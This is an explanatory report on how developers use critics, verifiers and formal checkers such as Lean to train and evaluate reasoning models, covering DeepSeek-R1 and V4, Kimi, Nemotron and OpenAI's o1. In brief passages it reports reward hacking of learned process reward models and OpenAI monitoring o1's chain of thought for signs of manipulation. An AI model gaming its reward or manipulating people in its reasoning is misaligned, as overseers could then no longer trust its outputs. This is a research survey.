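Three versions of the model write and revise proofs in a search based on DeepSeekMath-V2's. The first is the general release. The team fine-tuned the second on about 415,000 model-written examples, more than half of them judgments of proofs. They trained the third by reinforcement learning to write proofs, with no reward for judging them. The second and third also verify the proofs. Each judges every proof eight times, and the search accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it full marks.

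To test this rule, the team compared verifiers on 300 difficult proofs. The combined verdicts of three general models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) determined which proofs counted as correct. The last column is derived from the paper's rates, which imply 123 correct proofs and 177 incorrect ones.

| Verifier | Full marks required | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that were correct |
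|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 63% |
| Trained to write proofs | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned on proofs and judgments | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 83% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 92% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 65% |

Training made the verifiers much stricter. It is less clear whether it made them better at telling good proofs from bad, because the trained pair performs much like the general release when the rule drops to 12 of 16. The test may be unfair to the trained versions. The team chose the proofs partly by the scores those versions had given them, so the set contains many cases that are hard for them.

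Strictness is useful in this system because accepting an incorrect proof ends the search for that problem, whereas a correct proof that is rejected stays in the pool and the system can still submit it later.

More checks can also make an untrained verifier strict. In another experiment, each version ran the entire search alone on 30 problems, and a proof had to pass at least 60 checks without any objection. The general release accepted proofs for 23 problems, which earned 145 of a possible 161 points from the jury. The version fine-tuned on judgments accepted proofs for 21 problems, all of which earned full marks. When the jury also marked the best proof for each problem without an accepted one, the general release scored 162 out of 210 and the fine-tuned version 165. The version trained only to write proofs scored highest, with 180. Each run changed the writer and the verifier together,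 so the totals don't isolate the effect of either, but they provide little evidence that training for judging mattered most.

Every critic in this experiment, including the jury, is a language model, and they miss some of the same errors. At IMO 2026, the system's own verifiers and the jury both estimated its score at about 32. Both had given substantial credit to its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each proof one point. In the 300-proof test, the three Nemotron versions gave one proof full marks in all 24 judgments, even though a counterexample refutes its conclusion.

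### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker avoids these blind spots. In Lean, the most widely used checker in this field, a person or a model writes both a theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. If the proof compiles, it proves the theorem as written. Lean would always reject 144 − 105 = 49, however convincing the surrounding text.

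Lean is a critic that needs no training, and the result of its proof check can serve as a rule-based reward. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which also writes in Lean, had reached silver-medal standard together with a separate geometry solver, according to Huang and Yang.

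Writing the formal proof takes the most computation. Huang, Tang and colleagues cite a system that needs hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens on average for one Putnam problem. Writing and checking proofs in ordinary prose can take even more. The Nemotron system generated 2.31 billion tokens in its whole run at IMO 2026, though the six problems there are harder than most Putnam problems.

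Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the intended one. If a model translates the pencil problem with 30 pupils instead of 35, Lean will accept a valid proof that the school takes in 108 dollars. A person or another model has to compare the formal statement with the original question. Lean also can't check whether a proof is readable or important, or whether it credits earlier work. Partly for this reason, Feng, Trinh and colleagues argue that people should write the papers that report AI-generated results and take responsibility for everything in them.

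Lean also cannot check a proof written in ordinary language. Automatic translation still handles the ambiguity and range of such proofs poorly, according to Naik and colleagues. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to help label proofs for a verifier of ordinary-language proofs. A proof counts as correct only if its Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the written steps match the formal ones, so the labels still depend partly on a language model's judgment.

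## What developers of reasoning models have disclosed

Most of the experiments that used a critic as the training reward had executors with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The companies behind the leading reasoning models train much larger ones, so their choice of critics shows what they found worth the cost at that scale. These companies differ widely in how much they disclose.

DeepSeek published a full recipe for its reasoning model R1, including the failed attempts, which is the most useful kind of disclosure. A partial statement can still settle a single point, as when Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, said that it trained its model Kimi k1.5 without PRMs, value models or tree search. Press reports are weaker evidence because they often rely on unnamed sources. Much of the debate about OpenAI's o1 consisted of outsiders' inferences from prices and sample outputs, which are weaker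 still.

### DeepSeek-R1's rewards

The supplement to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025) lists the questions used in R1's reinforcement learning and the source of the reward for each kind of question.

| Subject | Questions | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with the known answer |
| Programming | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes | Tests |
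| Science | 22,000 | Match with the right option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check |
| Helpfulness | 66,000 | Trained reward model |
| Harmlessness | 12,000 | Second trained reward model |

R1's training included fine-tuned critics, although people often cite it as a model trained without them. DeepSeek trained two reward models on ranked responses and used them for requests such as creative writing and role-play. For reasoning, the reward came from fixed checks. DeepSeek left proofs out of the mathematics questions because proofs are hard to verify.

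The team also used a prompted critic. After a first round of reinforcement learning, the team sampled several responses to each question from the partly trained model and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples for further fine-tuning. When a fixed rule could not check a response, the team gave the response and a reference answer to DeepSeek-V3, a general model, and prompted it to explain its analysis and then say "correct" or "incorrect". In the pencil problem, DeepSeek-V3 would only have had to compare 98 with the reference answer, 78, which is much easier than finding the faulty subtraction unaided.

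DeepSeek reports that fixed rules and a judge given a reference answer both resisted reward hacking well. The judge worked best when the right answer was a phrase or a sentence, and it did not generalize well to long or open-ended writing.

The team first tried reinforcement learning with fixed checks on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers became repetitive as they got longer. The team saw clear gains only in models with 32 billion parameters or more.

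### Why DeepSeek left out process reward models

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in R1's development and gives three reasons for leaving them out. First, general reasoning has no obvious unit to score. The pencil solution divides into four steps, but R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 mathematics contests, and may check a result, abandon an idea and start again along the way. Second, automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too slow to produce in bulk. Third, DeepSeek calls reward hacking inevitable once a learned PRM supplies the reward, and retraining the PRM in response takes more compute and complicates the process.

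The first two reasons apply less to implicit PRMs, which don't need steps to be marked off or labeled. PRIME improved accuracy using an implicit PRM as part of its reward, so "inevitable" looks too strong. But PRIME's executor had 7 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion, and a PRM the size of R1 would take a lot of compute to run on every attempt.

DeepSeek concluded that the benefits of a process reward model (PRM) in its experiments were limited compared with the extra computation the PRM needed during large-scale reinforcement learning. It gives no accuracy figures for this and does not describe the PRM's size or the source of its labels. DeepSeek also accepts, citing earlier research, that PRMs are good at reranking finished answers and can assist guided search. It adds that its own failures do not show that PRMs cannot produce effective reasoning models.

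R1 is therefore strong evidence that a leading reasoning model can be trained without a PRM, but much weaker evidence about how much a well-made PRM would have improved it.

The supplement also gives some idea of how much a critic could have improved R1's answers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8% with one answer and 86.7%, or 26 problems, with a majority vote. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect critic choosing among the attempts would have solved 27. A critic could therefore have gained at most one problem over the vote, which needs nothing beyond the samples, though harder problems would leave more room for improvement.

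### Tree search and the value model

DeepSeek also failed to make Monte Carlo tree search work in training. This method, used in the Go program AlphaGo, explores many continuations of a position and concentrates on the promising ones. The team had the model divide its reasoning into parts so that the search could branch between them. A previously trained value model guided the search towards answers. The team then trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

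DeepSeek's attempt to improve a model through tree search did not scale, for two reasons. Text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and when the team capped the number of branches at each point, the search could get stuck in a local optimum. The search also depended on a value model at every branch, and it was hard to train one that was accurate at that level of detail. DeepSeek concludes that tree search can help a model answer questions if a good value model already exists, but that repeatedly improving a model through its own searches remains very difficult.

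A separate experiment in the supplement shows how a weak value model can spoil training even without a search. It compares GRPO with PPO. At each token *t*, PPO computes an advantage from the value model's forecasts V:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …, where δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

(This leaves out the discount on later rewards.) If λ is 1, the forecasts between token *t* and the final reward cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the forecast at token *t*. If λ is 0.95, the usual setting, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later gets a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the advantage depends almost entirely on the forecasts in between.

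On MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ was 0.95 and almost as well when it was 1. So PPO improved when it relied less on the value model's predictions from partial solutions. DeepSeek's explanation is that a model reasoning at length may later revise or contradict what it has written, so a partial solution is a poor guide to the final reward. This objection applies to value models, not to process reward models that only mark whether a step is correct.

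### The open-weight models that followed

Moonshot, a separate team from DeepSeek, says that Kimi k1.5 used neither step scores nor value models, which agrees with DeepSeek's experience. The same could be true of a system that uses a trained model to compare final answers with an answer key.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with both fixed checks and a critic. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model's technical report, the model received pass-or-fail rewards for mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, it acted as its own critic, comparing pairs of answers against rubrics, or written lists of what a good answer should contain. The notes also list "closed-loop refinement" of this critic, which suggests that its judging changed during training.

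*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in more detail. DeepSeek trained specialist models for different subjects, each with fine-tuning followed by GRPO. It used simple rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the others, it used a generative critic that judges attempts using rubrics. This critic replaced the kind of reward model DeepSeek had used for R1, which returns only a number and needs a lot of human annotation.

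DeepSeek uses the same model weights to write answers and to judge them, and trains both abilities together with reinforcement learning. It says that this makes the scores highly robust and that it needed only a small set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning when it judges. In its description, DeepSeek does not compare this critic with a separate critic or an untrained one. Joint training could either correct or reinforce a model's tendency to excuse its own errors.

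V4's critic complicates the debate over whether developers need fine-tuned critics. It is fine-tuned, since DeepSeek trained its weights for judging. But the same model is both executor and critic, so DeepSeek doesn't have to build or store a second one, and the critic can use every improvement in the executor's reasoning.

| Model | Fixed checks | Model that judges | What the judge was for |
|---|---|---|---|
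| DeepSeek-R1 | Answers, tests | Two trained reward models | Reward for general requests |
| | | DeepSeek-V3, prompted, with reference answers | Filtering reasoning examples |
| Kimi k1.5 | Not specified in Moonshot's statement | No PRM | – |
| Kimi K2 | Pass or fail | The model itself, with rubrics | Reward for subjective tasks |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules, tests | The executor itself, trained to judge, with rubrics | Reward for tasks that are hard to verify |

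The three recipes that describe their checks use fixed checks to reward solutions to problems with definite answers, and learned critics for tasks that have no such check. None of them uses a process reward model (PRM) for reasoning. DeepSeek's treatment of proofs is consistent with this. It left proofs out of R1's training, and when it later trained DeepSeekMath-V2 on them, it used a fine-tuned critic but did not return to step labels.

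### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. A year earlier, its researchers had published PRM800K and argued for step labels, so many people expected o1 to use a PRM. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that large-scale reinforcement learning taught o1 to use its chain of thought well, recognise its mistakes and try another approach when one isn't working, but it does not say what was rewarded.

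The post does disclose the use of a trained critic at test time, though not in training. On the 2024 AIME exams, o1 averaged 74% with one answer, 83% with a vote over 64 answers, and 93% when a "learned scoring function" reranked 1,000. This function is a fine-tuned critic, although the post doesn't say whether it scores steps or whole solutions. The critic had nearly sixteen times as many answers to choose from as the vote did, so the comparison is uneven. But votes usually stop improving well before 1,000 samples, so the critic probably accounts for a good part of the ten-point difference.

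OpenAI used the same kind of function in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. A version of o1 with extra training in programming wrote many candidate programs for each of six problems and could submit 50 per problem. The system chose which to submit using the contest's public tests, further tests written by a model, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, while random selection would have averaged 156. The three signals together produced this 57-point gain. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 points without any selection, which was above the gold-medal threshold.

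An OpenAI representative told developers that o1 is a "model" and "not a system", according to *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, an essay Nathan Lambert wrote for Interconnects just after the release. Lambert, who trains language models, nevertheless inferred that o1 had learned from process rewards and that it searched while answering. He thought o1 wrote several candidates for each step, rated them and continued from the best. To reconcile this with OpenAI's statement, he supposed that one model did both the writing and the rating.

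His evidence was indirect. o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens, which seemed high for a model he thought was no larger than GPT-4o. OpenAI had also published a chart in which accuracy rose steadily with the computation used to answer, which suggested that the number of candidates could be adjusted. The sample chains of thought also contained repeated checks of earlier work.

Three months later, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, Lambert argued instead that o1 produced one long chain of thought and was trained with rewards for verifiable outcomes. He showed that the chart could be made without search, by sampling many answers to each question, grouping them by length and plotting each group's accuracy. He had also seen self-checking phrases like "wait, let me check that" appear in Tulu 3, an open model he had helped train, after long training on outcome rewards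 alone.

Lambert's second account still includes a critic. He suspected that OpenAI used language models to judge intermediate reasoning, perhaps only in attempts that had reached a wrong answer. In the pencil problem, such a judge would find the bad subtraction in the attempt that ended in 98 and write a corrected line, and the executor would continue from there. He also thought process rewards might have helped create early training examples, without being used at scale. He gave up the idea that every step earned a reward.

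DeepSeek-R1 later made the simpler account more believable, because it matched o1 on AIME 2024 without a PRM or tree search in training. In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%. This doesn't establish how OpenAI trained o1.

OpenAI also wrote in its post that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto o1's chain of thought, because it wanted the option of monitoring that reasoning for signs of manipulation. This restriction excludes a critic that rewards polite or compliant reasoning, but would be compatible with one that rewards correct arithmetic.

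### The "universal verifier"

Press reports in 2025 said OpenAI had a "universal verifier", a model that grades other models' answers even in subjects with no fixed way to check them. If the reports are right, the verifier is a critic used in training, and it would extend reinforcement learning well beyond mathematics and code.

The best public evidence comes from three OpenAI researchers, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, whose model reached gold-medal standard at IMO 2025 with proofs in ordinary language. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said that earlier reinforcement learning had focused on verifiable rewards, and that the team was excited by progress on hard-to-verify tasks. The methods were general, and OpenAI had used them or planned to use them in other systems. Brown said the model had used parallel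 computation with several agents, but that they could not give much detail about the exact techniques. None of the three mentioned a universal verifier.

Reinforcement learning on proofs needs a source of reward, so it is likely from the interview that OpenAI used some kind of critic. It could have been a fine-tuned verifier like DeepSeek's, a general model with a rubric, or the executor judging its own work. Hsu said that after a great deal of computation, the model responded "no answer" to the sixth problem instead of inventing a proof. Training with a good critic might produce that response, but so might a reward for admitting failure. The three former medallists graded each finished proof, and their role has no bearing on how OpenAI trained the model.

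DeepSeek's findings give reason to doubt the word "universal", because its judge worked well with reference answers but poorly on open-ended tasks, where correctness is partly a matter of opinion. But Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 both use a language model with rubrics to reward work that no rule can check. OpenAI could plausibly have a broad critic of that kind too, and it would not have to be equally reliable in every subject.

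### What disclosures leave out

The absence of a critic from a finished model is poor evidence that its developer never used one. A comment on Lambert's second essay describes how a developer could use a search only to produce training data. Suppose an executor writes several solutions to the pencil problem, and a critic prefers the one that ends in 78 to the one that ends in 98. The developer could then join the two into a single text that begins with the wrong subtraction, checks it and corrects it. A model trained on many such texts would write one chain with a correction in it, without running a critic when a user asked a question.

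DeepSeek's smaller models are a similar documented case. The R1-Distill models, which appeared earlier as executors and prompted critics, learned only by imitating about 800,000 examples from R1's pipeline, without reinforcement learning and so without a reward. But the reasoning examples had already passed a fixed check or DeepSeek-V3's judgment. In the final stage of DeepSeek-V4's training, the model also learns by imitation, using text it writes itself. It imitates the specialists, which had learned from the critic.

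Critics used by one company can also influence another company's models through training data. *Kimi K3* (2026) attributes part of the model's efficiency gain over K2 to "refined training and data recipes". *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested whether leading models could tell which laboratory's model had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised most texts from Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 but attributed nearly every Kimi K3 text to Claude. The paper also cites a report by the US National Security Agency and other agencies that Moonshot had trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. If so, any critics that helped to train Claude also influenced K3, and an account of Moonshot's own rewards would not show that influence.

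DeepSeek discloses that DeepSeek-R1's base model had some exposure of this kind. Its training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add such answers deliberately. To test whether reasoning could develop without examples from o1, the team applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, so the gains did not depend on copying a reasoning model. However, the team's own early 7-billion-parameter model had failed to improve.

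Open weights let anyone with the hardware run a model and test how well it judges reasoning, but they don't fill these gaps because they don't show which rewards the developer used to train it. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) notes that "open source" in AI mainly means releasing the weights. Moonshot did this in late 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model so far.

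A company's published research does not necessarily show how it trained its released models. Alibaba's Qwen team built some of the strongest public PRMs, yet it trained its reasoning model QwQ-32B to solve problems using rewards for final answers. OpenAI's work on PRM800K is likewise not a reliable guide to how o1 was trained. Google DeepMind has described the verifier in Aletheia, a research system, and its researchers have experimented with training Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations with a critic that saw reference solutions. Neither disclosure identifies the rewards used to train the Gemini models that Google sells. Anthropic's adviser tool combines finished Claude models, so it doesn't reveal whether critics helped to train them.

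Whom a company hires is weaker evidence of how its models work than its research is. Lambert lists Brown's work on search at OpenAI among the reasons people expected o1 to search. The expectation was reasonable, since Brown had earlier built programs that played poker and the board game Diplomacy. But a company may hire such a person to explore an idea it later drops, or to work on a system that comes years later.

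Competition is an ordinary reason for AI developers to withhold details of their methods. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's raw chain of thought from users. A company with that concern would not disclose a valuable critic and would have little reason to announce that it had none.
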